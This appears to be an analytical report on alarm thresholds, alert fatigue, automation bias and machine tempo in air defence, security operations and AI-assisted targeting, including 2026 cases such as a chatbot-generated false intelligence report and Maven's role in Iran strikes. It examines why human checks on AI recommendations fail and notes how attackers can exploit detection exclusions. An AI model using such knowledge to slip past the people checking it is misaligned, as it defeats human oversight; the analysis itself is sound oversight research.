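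Newer monitors have not removed the problem. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, counted 48 studies of alerts from wearable devices, of which 30 reported negative effects, 14 positive and 4 mixed. Some staff had deliberately disabled alarms. The effect of false alarms on drivers is inconsistent. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored both reliable and unreliable warnings, and several earlier simulator studies had found similar compliance at different false-alarm rates.

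### How lowering the threshold can backfire

Suppose the battery's machine flags 0.1 per cent of harmless tracks, and the crew responds to alarms at a rate equal to the PPV, the share of alarms that are real. About half the alarms are real, and the crew responds to 46 per cent of threats. After a missile gets through, the command lowers the threshold until the machine flags 1 per cent of harmless tracks. This raises the share of threats the machine detects from 94 to 99 per cent, but now only 9 per cent of alarms are real, so the crew responds to only 9 per cent of threats. When another missile gets through, the command lowers the threshold again. Each repetition brings the system closer to an alarm that sounds constantly and that the crew ignores.

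Lowering the threshold after a missed threat does help if the threshold starts out too strict. At a false-alarm rate of 0.001 per cent, most of the missed threats are ones the machine never flagged, so a lower threshold helps until the rate reaches roughly 0.01 per cent. Beyond that point the feedback becomes self-reinforcing, because lowering the threshold leads to more missed threats, which prompt the command to lower it again. A command that has missed a threat therefore needs to know whether the alarm sounded. If it did and nobody acted, lowering the threshold is probably a mistake.

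Making an alarm louder does not change its positive predictive value (PPV), the share of its alerts that are true. It may help a crew that did not hear the alarm, but Dixon and colleagues offer, as one explanation for why false alarms hurt students' performance on their other task, that the frequent sounds grabbed their attention.

The evidence for the steps of this loop is uneven. Laboratory experiments have measured the drop in response after false alarms, but hospital results are mixed. Real incidents show that this drop can lead people to miss a true alarm. In April 2016, three fishermen drowned off Scotland when their boat flooded. According to *A Framework for Selecting and Assessing Wearable Sensors*, the crew had switched off the flood alarm because false alarms kept waking them. *After the Breach* (2024) attributes the 2013 data theft at the retailer Target to analysts missing a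 true alert among false ones.

The way people assign blame supports the next step, in which a miss leads someone to lower the threshold. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* (2026) contrasts false alarms with missed warnings for volcanoes. Observers later judged the 1976 evacuation around La Soufrière justified, although no major eruption followed. The failures to warn at Ontake in 2014 and Whakaari in 2019 drew lasting criticism. An official who remembers both has good reason to prefer a sensitive alarm, but this does not show what officials do. In the last step, the lower threshold produces more false alarms, as signal detection theory predicts if the detector and the mix of tracks stay the same.

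### The opposite correction in computer security

People who live with an alarm every day often raise its threshold so that it goes off less. Analysts in a security operations centre watch an organisation's computers for attacks. Those studied in *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) estimated that close to 99 per cent of their alerts were false alarms. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) cites measurements from one centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. About 0.01 per cent of them, or between 2 and 13 a day, were linked to true attacks. Another 49 per cent correctly matched the pattern they were meant to catch but had an innocent explanation. A detector can therefore work as designed and still wear out the people who read its alerts.

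The usual remedy for false alarms is an *exclusion*, an instruction not to raise an alert in a specific circumstance, such as when a trusted program performs a suspicious-looking action. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran traced exclusions through nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public library of detection rules. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. By the researchers' estimate, 87 per cent of exclusions were still in force after three years, and exclusions lasted just as long when the rule was the library's only way to detect an attack technique.

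Opponents can also exploit exclusions to avoid detection. Of those based on a file's location or name, 64 per cent would cover any ordinary program with the right filename. If an air defence command set its software to ignore small, slow objects because birds kept setting off the alarm, an enemy who learned of the rule could build small, slow drones that the software would ignore.

A large difference in feedback delay would explain why exclusions are added more readily than they are withdrawn. A false alarm annoys someone within minutes, and that person can add an exclusion to silence it the same day. But the blind spot an exclusion leaves produces no signal until an attacker uses it, and perhaps not even then. Such a system would silence more and more alarms for years, then abruptly restore them after a disaster.

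Long and Evans, cited by Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, found that maintainers of two public libraries had alternated between widening about a third of the detection rules and changing them to suppress false alarms, without settling. This resembles an oscillation, and unlike most evidence about alarm thresholds, it comes from a dated record of every change. But it does not establish that maintainers widened the rules because of missed attacks. They also widen a rule when they learn of a new attack technique, and a change to a rule's text cannot show whether analysts had stopped responding to its alerts.

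AI can break the loop by raising the PPV, if it filters out false alarms without discarding true ones. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 87 core studies of such filters and related tools, only a small number of which had tested them in working centres. Most used public benchmarks or simulations, where the data do not change as analysts tire or attackers adapt. Analysts also never see the alerts a filter removes, so they may not notice when it discards true ones. To find out what it was losing, a centre would have to send them a random sample of the discarded alerts.

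## Automation bias: how trust in the machine grows and collapses

People may believe a machine too readily after seeing it succeed many times, or respond to it too little after hearing too many false alarms. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a machine instead of checking for oneself, and so to follow its recommendations or miss what it does not flag. This matters for stability because human checking is often the only part of a decision loop that can correct the machine's errors. If a good record leads people to check less, the loop loses corrective feedback while appearing more reliable.

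### Bias, complacency and justified reliance

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, distinguish two kinds of mistake. In an *error of commission*, a person follows an incorrect direction from the machine, for example when a crew fires at an airliner because the computer classifies it as a missile. In an *error of omission*, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, for example when the crew overlooks a real missile that the computer has classified as a bird.

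*Complacency* means checking the machine less than the situation warrants. A complacent crew can go months without a mistake if the machine happens to be right.

Relying on a machine without checking it can be sensible. A check is worthwhile only if the average loss it prevents is greater than the effort it takes. If 1 per cent of recommendations are wrong and a two-minute check catches every error, skipping the check is reasonable as long as an error does less harm than losing 200 minutes of work. It may therefore be reasonable to skip the check for a supply form, but not for an air strike.

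A missed error is weak evidence of complacency. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that even a person who divides attention perfectly among several instruments will sometimes be looking at the wrong one when an error occurs. To show complacency, an experimenter has to show that the person checked less often than the best strategy requires.

### The founding experiments

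In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave 80 students a simplified flight task. Half had a computer aid that announced events and recommended actions. The experimenters told these students the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always right. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without an aid. When the aid recommended something the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time. These figures cover only the few events the aid got wrong, so they do not show that it made students perform worse overall.

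Professional pilots made similar mistakes. In a simulator study that Mosier, Skitka and others published in 1998, a false message reported an engine fire while the other instruments showed a healthy engine. Every pilot who responded to the message shut the engine down, and many later recalled confirming signs that had never appeared.

Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh showed in 1993 that the pattern of a machine's failures, as well as their number, affects how many of them people catch. Their participants steered, managed fuel and supervised an automated engine monitor. They caught about 33 per cent of the monitor's failures when its reliability stayed constant and about 82 per cent when it alternated between high and low. People who had only the monitor to watch caught nearly all of its failures, so competition for attention was an important reason for the misses.

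Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap, because both involve directing attention away from the information that would expose an error. Both affected experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not eliminate either.

Training and accountability have each reduced some automation bias errors in experiments. In an experiment that Skitka and colleagues published in 2000, training on automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. Adding a second crew member reduced neither. In another experiment from the same year, students made fewer errors of both kinds when the experimenters held them accountable for accuracy or overall performance. Requiring a second person to sign a strike order may therefore add little if both people look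 at the same recommendation and neither is accountable for checking it.

### Evidence from national security and from language models

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested automation bias in a military setting in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). Their preregistered experiment covered a representative sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants first judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Some then received advice from a human analyst or an AI system, described as either more or less competent. Participants could then change their answers, which showed how much the advice influenced them.

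People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those with the most knowledge. Task difficulty, people's general trust in AI and how the adviser's competence was described also affected whether they changed their answers.

A short introductory course could therefore move officers who mildly distrust AI into the group most likely to trust it too much. But Horowitz and Kahn did not randomly assign participants' knowledge of AI, and people who know a lot about AI differ from others in many other ways. Their participants were also members of the public taking a survey, with no aircraft at risk. The experiment is good evidence that susceptibility to automation bias varies with experience, but weaker evidence of how a trained air defence crew would behave.

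Large language models may be harder to check than simple classifiers because they give reasons along with an answer. In 2025, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues asked 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of AI training, to diagnose six written cases with advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored about 73 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for those given error-free advice. The training evidently did not protect them fully, but because every doctor had received it, the experiment cannot show whether it helped.

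In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 people who used generative AI in office work. Those who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking about its output, and those who were more confident in their own ability reported more. The survey relied on people's descriptions of their own thinking and cannot establish cause and effect. It also did not involve officers or intelligence analysts, whose work resembles these office tasks but who often cannot find out for months whether an assessment was right.

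### How trust changes over time

In a 1992 experiment, John Lee and Neville Moray measured how trust changed while people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant, which they could control by hand or leave to automatic controllers. Trust fell when a fault appeared and then recovered gradually. It depended on past faults and performance as well as current ones. In a second study, published in 1994, Lee and Moray found that people generally used the automatic controllers when their trust in them exceeded their confidence in their own manual control. People also tended to stay with whichever mode they were already using.

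Ji Gao and John Lee turned these findings into a model in 2006. An operator's preference for the machine, $P$, moves towards the difference between trust $T$ and self-confidence $C$. Without its random variation, the rule is

$$P_{\text{next}} = (1-s)P + s(T-C)$$

where $s$ sets how quickly preference responds. The operator hands control to the machine when $P$ rises above a threshold $\theta$, and takes it back only when $P$ falls below $-\theta$. In between, the operator carries on as before.

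Suppose self-confidence is 0.6 and $\theta$ is 0.2. An operator working by hand switches to the machine only once trust exceeds 0.8, but an operator already using the machine keeps it until trust falls below 0.4. Because of this hysteresis, two equally skilled operators whose trust is 0.6 could have settled into opposite habits, one using the machine and the other working by hand.

Gao and Lee's model includes another feedback loop, because people learn how well the machine performs mainly by using it. An operator who keeps using a good machine gathers evidence in its favour, while one who gives up on a faulty machine may never find out that engineers have repaired it. Showing operators the machine's results while they work manually could make this less likely.

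Experiments on *algorithm aversion*, the reluctance to use a machine after seeing it fail, support the idea that trust falls sharply. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found in 2015 that people who had watched a forecasting algorithm make mistakes were less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster.

Kahn and colleagues quote an email that shows how trust can rise slowly, written by Jon McNeill, then president of the carmaker Tesla. McNeill tested the company's Autopilot in the weeks before its first fatal crash in the United States, in 2016. He became so comfortable with it that he missed motorway exits while absorbed in emails and calls, although he knew this was not a recommended use.

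### How a better machine can receive less checking

An original toy model, with invented numbers and no data behind it, shows what can happen when trust reduces checking. Trust $T$ runs from 0 to 1. After each case in which the person notices no error, trust rises by $a(1-T)$. After a noticed error, it falls by $bT$. Because a person who trusts more checks less, the chance of noticing any given error is $1-T$. If the machine errs in a share $\varepsilon$ of cases, the average change in trust per case is

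$$\Delta T = (1-T)\bigl[a(1-\varepsilon)-\varepsilon(b-a)T\bigr]$$

Trust stops changing when it is complete, or when the expression in square brackets is zero:

$$T^* = \frac{a(1-\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon(b-a)}$$

Let $a$ be 0.01 and $b$ be 0.5. One noticed error then halves trust. If trust falls from 0.9 to 0.45, it takes about 170 cases without another noticed error to return to 0.9. The settled value $T^*$ reaches 1 when $\varepsilon = a/b$, which here is 2 per cent. If the machine errs less often than that, average trust drifts up to 1 and the person stops checking.

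| Machine's error rate | Settled trust | Errors noticed per 1,000 cases | Errors missed per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.18 | 82 | 18 |
| 5% | 0.39 | 31 | 19 |
| 3% | 0.66 | 10 | 20 |
| 2% | 1 | 0 | 20 |
| 1% | 1 | 0 | 10 |

As the machine's error rate falls from 10 per cent to 2, the number of errors that get through rises slightly, because people reduce their checking by enough to cancel the improvement. Below 2 per cent, fewer errors get through as the machine improves, but people no longer catch any of the errors it still makes. A command that counted only the errors its staff noticed would see the count fall from 82 to zero and could conclude that the problem was solved.

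The average also leaves out the effect of luck. Each case without a noticed error raises trust, which makes the next error harder to notice. Eventually, a crew has a run of such cases after which it never notices another error. This typically happens within a few thousand cases at a 5 per cent error rate, and takes tens of thousands at 10 per cent. Any one crew's trust therefore stays around 0.39 only temporarily, although that level is permanent in the equation for the average.

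Real crews can learn of the computer's errors without checking its output themselves. If a battery shoots down a friendly aircraft, its crew will hear about it, however much they trust the computer. Adding such news to the model would prevent permanent complete trust, but trust would collapse only after the harm was done. The crew might then ignore a computer that is right 99 times out of 100, and let through missiles that it correctly identifies.

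People can also see a machine's error and blame something else. Kahn and colleagues describe how faulty accounting software at the UK Post Office led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, the people who run local branches. Their accusers found it easier to believe that hundreds of them were thieves than that the software was wrong. In the toy model's terms, the accusers did not count the shortfalls in the accounts as machine errors, so their trust in the software did not fall.

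The model fits another reported case poorly. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) cites reporting by *+972 Magazine* that Israeli personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI system that identified people as targets in Gaza, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10 per cent of the time. In the toy model, trust settles at 0.18 with that error rate. The personnel may rarely have learned of individual mistakes, or they may have approved identifications they did not fully trust because their command wanted more strikes. If pressure from command was the reason, telling personnel to trust the machine less would change little.

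### When people and AI learn each other's biases

If engineers train AI on human judgements, and people then learn from the AI, a bias can pass back and forth between them. In *How Human–AI Feedback Loops Alter Human Perceptual, Emotional and Social Judgements* (*Nature Human Behaviour*), Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot tested parts of this loop on 1,401 participants.

In one task, people glanced at a group of 12 faces and judged whether the faces were, on average, more happy or more sad. The correct answer was "sad" half the time, but people chose it about 53 per cent of the time. An AI trained on their answers chose it about 65 per cent of the time. New participants then saw the AI's judgements alongside their own. They had no clear bias at first, but by the end they chose "sad" about 56 per cent of the time.

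An AI can enlarge a small bias just by learning to predict its training data. If people label an ambiguous picture "sad" 53 times out of 100, a system that always picks the most likely label will label it "sad" every time.

The AI enlarged a human bias of 3 percentage points to 15, a factor of five. People who worked with it acquired a bias of about 6 points, or two-fifths of the AI's. Multiplying these ratios gives a rough estimate of 2 for the loop's gain. If engineers retrained the AI on those people's judgements and both ratios stayed the same, the bias would double with each round. This projection extrapolates from a single pass, and the growth would have to slow as the bias approached its limit. The growth would not occur if engineers trained the AI on the correct answers.

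The same study also found conditions under which the loop does not run away. An AI trained on accurate labels did not develop the bias, and working with an accurate AI improved people's judgements of the direction of moving dots. People also influenced one another much less than the AI influenced them. They took on less bias from an AI when the experimenters presented its answers as another person's, so part of the effect came from what people believe about machines.

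A command could create this loop by training its next target classifier on targets that analysts approved with the help of the current one. Approval would then count as evidence of accuracy even if the analysts had merely agreed with the software. Correcting the bias would require training data that includes some judgements analysts made without seeing the classifier's recommendation, or evidence from the ground about what the targets were.

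### The false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war in Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military with the false claim that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the incident for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

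ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) gives a detailed summary of CNN's account. An analyst at Special Operations Command, which oversees US special operations forces, entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The information had come from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence, which comes from intercepted communications and other electronic signals, and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the findings into the format of a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

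The military began preparing to intercept the ship, with armed personnel getting ready to board and aircraft already in the air. Shortly before the operation was due to start, officials looked more closely at the report. They discovered that the analyst had produced it with AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and the operation did not go ahead.

Every part of this account comes from unnamed sources, and a passage from CNN's article reproduced in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) gives the number behind each claim. Four people described the plan to intercept the ship. Two said that armed personnel were preparing to board, and one of those two and another person said that aircraft were in the air. Only one called the report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war". The claim about war is a judgement about what China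 would have done, and a boarding might have ended in a diplomatic protest.

The many later articles about the incident add little confirmation because they repeat CNN's reporting. A Defense Department official told the Daily Beast that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports or alleged operational planning (Ornedo, 2026, *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*). The department also defended its "rigorous verification" of intelligence (Europa Press, 2026, *EEUU defiende su "verificación rigurosa" de Inteligencia*). CNN could not determine what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. The difference between the two kinds of chatbot may be small, since a former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones.

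Keating calls the incident an apparent textbook case of automation bias. That is a plausible reading of the analyst's part in it, but the public account does not show what evidence the analyst had or whether the analyst tried to check the answer. Keating also quotes Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. Schneider said that bad intelligence officers failed to question their data long before AI, but that AI makes it easier to be confident while knowing less about where the data came from.

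The term "automation bias" fits the people who received the report less well. They appear to have learned only at the last moment that AI had produced it, so until then they had no reason to think they were relying on a machine. Schuler (2026) notes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like conventional intelligence. The second use of AI may therefore have done as much damage as the first, because it removed a cue that could have prompted someone to check.

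Suppose four people read a report in turn, and each independently has a 30 per cent chance of checking the sources if the report carries an AI label, but only a 5 per cent chance if it looks routine. On these invented figures, the chance that at least one of them checks is 76 per cent with the label and 19 per cent without it. The real gap could be larger or smaller, because readers often assume that someone earlier has already checked.

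The chatbot's interpretation was wrong, the analyst passed it on, and the military circulated the report and began to act before anyone had found the mistake. According to CNN's sources, different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different AI tools and have no single standard for verifying their output. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in China's state-run *Global Times*, quotes Shen Yi of Fudan University, who blamed the risk on putting speed ahead of verification. The public account is consistent with that explanation but does not show that anyone skipped a check to save time.

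The review just before the operation caught the error. Nobody has publicly explained what prompted that review. If the military always re-examines the underlying intelligence before boarding a foreign ship, its procedures worked as intended, though very late. If the review happened only because one official had doubts, the next false report could get through.

This counts as an error rather than an instability. The false report set off a chain of preparations, but no source describes those preparations producing further false reports or making officials more certain of the first one. Officials also had more time than air defence crews often have, because a cargo ship moves slowly. They could still examine the evidence and call off the boarding after the aircraft had taken off.

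## Machine tempo: what a human supervisor has time to stop

An air defence supervisor may have less than a minute to stop a launch after the computer announces it, whereas the officials who called off the boarding of the Chinese ship had longer. *Machine tempo* is the rate at which the automated parts of a command produce tracks, recommendations or actions. As it rises, supervisors may no longer have time to stop a wrong action, even if they keep full authority to do so.

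### The veto as a race

Suppose the computer announces that it will fire in $W$ seconds unless the supervisor stops it, and the target is a friendly aircraft. The supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, then understand the situation and act before the window closes. The chance of stopping the shot is

$$P_{\text{stop}} = q\,R(W)$$

where $q$ is the chance of noticing and $R(W)$ is the chance that a supervisor who has noticed finishes in time.

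In an invented example, $q$ is 0.8. Understanding and acting take 5 seconds plus a random time that averages 15 seconds, so $R(W) = 1-e^{-(W-5)/15}$.

| Window | Supervisor finishes in time | Wrong shot stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 0% | 0% |
| 10 seconds | 28% | 23% |
| 20 seconds | 63% | 51% |
| 40 seconds | 90% | 72% |
| 60 seconds | 97% | 78% |

Lengthening the window from 10 to 20 seconds more than doubles the chance of stopping a wrong shot. Lengthening it beyond 60 seconds adds at most two percentage points, because the supervisor never notices a fifth of the wrong shots. Even with a 78 per cent chance of stopping each wrong shot, the chance that at least one in five gets through is 71 per cent.

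### What happens when time runs out

If the supervisor has not finished when the window closes, the system defaults to holding fire under permission and to firing under negation. With a 20-second window and the same numbers, 49 per cent of wrong shots go ahead under negation. Only 13 per cent do under permission, because a wrong shot then goes ahead only if the supervisor finishes in time and misses the error. But permission also blocks correct shots when the supervisor runs out of time. If the supervisor never deliberately rejects a correct shot, only 63 per cent of correct shots go ahead under permission, compared with all of them under negation.

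The gap between the two arrangements is 37 percentage points for wrong shots and for correct ones, because both gaps consist of the cases in which the supervisor ran out of time. Negation is therefore the better default only if

$$(1-p)\,C_M > p\,C_F$$

where $p$ is the share of those unfinished cases in which the shot is wrong, $C_F$ is the harm from a wrong shot and $C_M$ is the harm from withholding a correct one. The length of the window does not appear. A shorter window makes the choice of default matter more, but it changes which default is better only if it changes $p$.

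If 2 per cent of the unfinished cases are wrong, permission is better only when a wrong shot does more than 49 times as much harm as a withheld one. That is unlikely when a missile is about to hit a crowded base, which is the reasoning behind the Patriot's automatic mode. It is more likely when the target is a building that will still be standing tomorrow, because waiting a day to strike it may do almost no harm. Difficult cases take longest to judge, so they are more likely to be left unfinished, and they are probably wrong more often than easy ones. A command that estimates $p$ from all its shots may therefore underestimate it.

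### Several engagements at once

A supervisor who needs 20 seconds to check an engagement can check three in a 60-second window. If twelve appear together, a wrong one has a one-in-four chance of being checked, and the chance of stopping it falls to 20 per cent.

Robotics researchers call the number of machines one person can supervise the *fan-out*. A common estimate, which Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich helped develop in the early 2000s, is

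$$N = 1 + \frac{\text{time a machine can run unattended}}{\text{time it needs from the person}}$$

One person can supervise 11 survey drones (a fan-out of 11) if each flies unattended for ten minutes and then needs one minute of attention. A weapon that may announce a wrong shot at any moment must be checked far more often. If the supervisor has 60 seconds to stop a shot and each check takes 20 seconds, they can leave each weapon unattended for only 40 seconds, so the fan-out is three.

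Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain tested in 2007 how many simulated missiles one person could redirect in flight, giving 42 US Navy personnel 8, 12 or 16 to manage. With 16 missiles, their performance and their awareness of the situation were significantly worse. The results suggested that performance declines once a person is busy for more than about 70 per cent of the time.

More recent field exercises seem to contradict such a low limit. Julie Adams and colleagues studied commanders who each directed a swarm of more than 100 ground and air robots for DARPA, the US defence research agency. The commanders' estimated workload often crossed the overload threshold, but only for a few minutes at a time, and they completed their missions. However, they gave tasks to groups of robots and did not judge each robot's actions separately. One person may therefore be able to direct a hundred robots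 without being able to catch one that is about to shoot at the wrong target.

### How well people notice errors on watch

Norman Mackworth measured the decline of vigilance in the 1940s, after Britain's Royal Air Force found that radar operators were missing submarines. Participants spent two hours watching a pointer move round a blank dial and reporting its occasional double jumps. They missed about 16 per cent of the double jumps in the first half-hour and about 26 per cent in the second.

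A 2021 experiment by Hamid Karimi-Rouzbahani, Alexandra Woolgar and Anina Rich used a task closer to a veto. Participants watched dots move towards an object. The dots normally turned away by themselves, and participants pressed a button when one failed to turn. Their performance declined over the session when such failures were rare, but not when they were frequent. In 2018, Eric Greenlee, Patricia DeLucia and David Newton found a similar decline among people monitoring a simulated self-driving car, who detected fewer hazards and responded more slowly as the 40 minutes went on.

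People also miss more targets when targets are rare, even if they are not tired. In a 2005 experiment modelled on baggage screening, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did. If the same rates applied to a machine's errors, improving the machine from 50 per cent wrong to 1 per cent wrong would cut the errors that get past the supervisor from 35 per 1,000 cases to 3, even though the supervisor would catch only 70 per cent of the machine's errors instead of 93 per cent.

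### How long people take to regain control

The best measurements of the time factor, $R(W)$, come from research on automated cars. Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies in 2019 and found that drivers needed an average of about 2.7 seconds to take over. Many of those experiments simulated emergencies. When Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton let drivers take over without urgency in 2017, the times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds.

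Drivers can take hold of the wheel much faster than they can understand the traffic around them. In another 2017 experiment, Zhenji Lu, Xander Coster and Joost de Winter showed 34 people traffic scenes lasting between 1 and 20 seconds, then asked them to reconstruct where the other cars were and how fast they were moving. Estimates of position stopped improving after 7 to 12 seconds, while estimates of speed were still improving at 20 seconds. In 2014, Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after taking over.

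A ten-second veto window would therefore give a typical driver time to press a button, but perhaps not enough time to work out whether to press it. An air defence crew trains harder than a driver and may do better, though it also has to monitor a more complicated situation than a three-lane road. The drivers also had an easier task because an alarm usually signalled when to take over. A supervisor whose computer has misclassified an aircraft gets no such alarm, because the computer has not detected an error.

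### What Directive 3000.09 requires

American policy sets no minimum veto time and no maximum number of weapons per supervisor. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) requires weapons to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They may exercise that judgement before the weapon is activated, so the directive does not require a person to approve each shot. Annett and Giordano (2026) write in *Losing the Loop* that the directive mandates human involvement in all engagements, which is true only if designing the software and authorising its use count as involvement.

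Some of the requirements affect whether an operator can veto an action in time. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), operators must be trained to understand the system's limits in realistic conditions, and the system's interface must be "readily understandable to trained operators". A clear display could make operators more likely to notice an error and to act in time.

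Senior officials must also review autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The directive exempts some supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against time-critical or saturation attacks, provided they do not select people as targets. For other weapons, the deputy secretary can waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need", according to Breaking Defense.

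The White House ordered the update on 5 June 2026, with a deadline of 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published it by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest public version. A week after the order, US senator Gallego (2026) asked the defence secretary how the department would manage the risks if a new version shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. A Senate panel has since approved its own rules for autonomous weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, but this approval does not make them law.

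### The DASH experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. The second, in July and August, tested software that matches weapons to targets. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that the software produced recommendations in less than ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as teams without it, with similar accuracy. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in one hour. Reading 6,000 solutions at ten seconds each would take a person almost 17 hours.

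A commander needs only one good solution per problem, so nobody has to read all of the roughly 300 solutions, but the software's ranking then determines which few a person sees. One algorithm's recommendations were valid only 70 per cent of the time, although the Air Force said a single adjustment would have raised this above 90 per cent.

In the third experiment, in September, people and software produced *courses of action*, plans for using several units together. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the software produced plans in under a minute and that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans were viable.

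The comparison was not entirely even. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), the organisers deliberately gave the human planners unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. The company behind the best tool had cleaned and reformatted the briefing data beforehand. None of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. Generating courses of action is also only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's planning model. If the other 12 still took an hour in total, the software would shorten the whole process from 79 minutes to about 61.

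The result still weakens the assumption that slower human work is safer. But at 97 per cent, only about one plan in 33 is bad, and people on watch tend to miss errors that rare.

### A thousand targets in a day

The opening of the war in Iran on 28 February 2026 was a much larger test of machine tempo. The US military used the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. According to Arms Control Today's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture, found the unit best placed to strike each target, and generated attack plans. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* says Maven condensed hours or days of work into minutes.

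Keating, citing Bloomberg, writes that Maven enabled strikes on 1,000 targets on the first day. The Decoder reports that Claude, an Anthropic AI model that ran inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets that day. The first claim is about targets struck and the second is about targets suggested, so they do not establish that software proposed every target the military hit.

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. The table shows the average time available per review if people check every target within those 24 hours, without breaks.

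| Reviewers on duty at any time | One review per target | Two separate reviews per target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| 10 | 14 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 50 | 72 minutes | 36 minutes |
| 200 | 4.8 hours | 2.4 hours |

If a careful check takes two hours, the command needs 83 reviewers on duty around the clock, or 250 people in eight-hour shifts. This is an illustration, not an estimate of what happened in Iran, because planners can check many targets before a war begins. But these checks go out of date, and repeating them on the day is subject to the same time limit.

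### The Minab school strike

One of the first day's strikes hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the town of Minab. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media, cited by Egypt Independent, gave a toll of 168 children and 14 adults. The US military has not officially accepted responsibility, but The Washington Post (2026) reported in March that the military's initial investigation pointed to an American strike, and that the probable cause was an intelligence error on the target list.

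There is strong evidence that the data was outdated. The school stood on a block that also held buildings of Iran's Revolutionary Guard navy, which Just Security describes as a lawful target. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that a fence had separated the school from the base between 2013 and 2016. The school later gained three public entrances, a sports field and walls painted blue and pink. The Defense Intelligence Agency's records still labelled the building a military target when they reached Central Command, the headquarters running the war. The Decoder, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, writes that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the note went unseen because the military's systems did not share it.

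Accounts conflict on what role the AI played. In March, unnamed officials told The New York Times that AI was "unlikely" to be the cause, according to Gizmodo, and Semafor's sources blamed people. In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review who gave several causes. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarises them as flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. The headline goes further than this list, in which overreliance on AI is one of four causes. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes. In October, David Petraeus, a retired US general, said he believed a human had made the final decision. The Pentagon had still not published its inquiry.

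These accounts are partly compatible. Maven could have recommended the building because the agency's record listed it as military, and a person could then have approved it for the same reason. Semafor points out that reviewers who had only the outdated information had little reason to doubt it. Their chance of noticing the error, $q$ in the veto formula, was close to zero, and an extra hour with the same record would hardly have raised it. More time would have helped only if they had used it to obtain new images or find the analyst's note.

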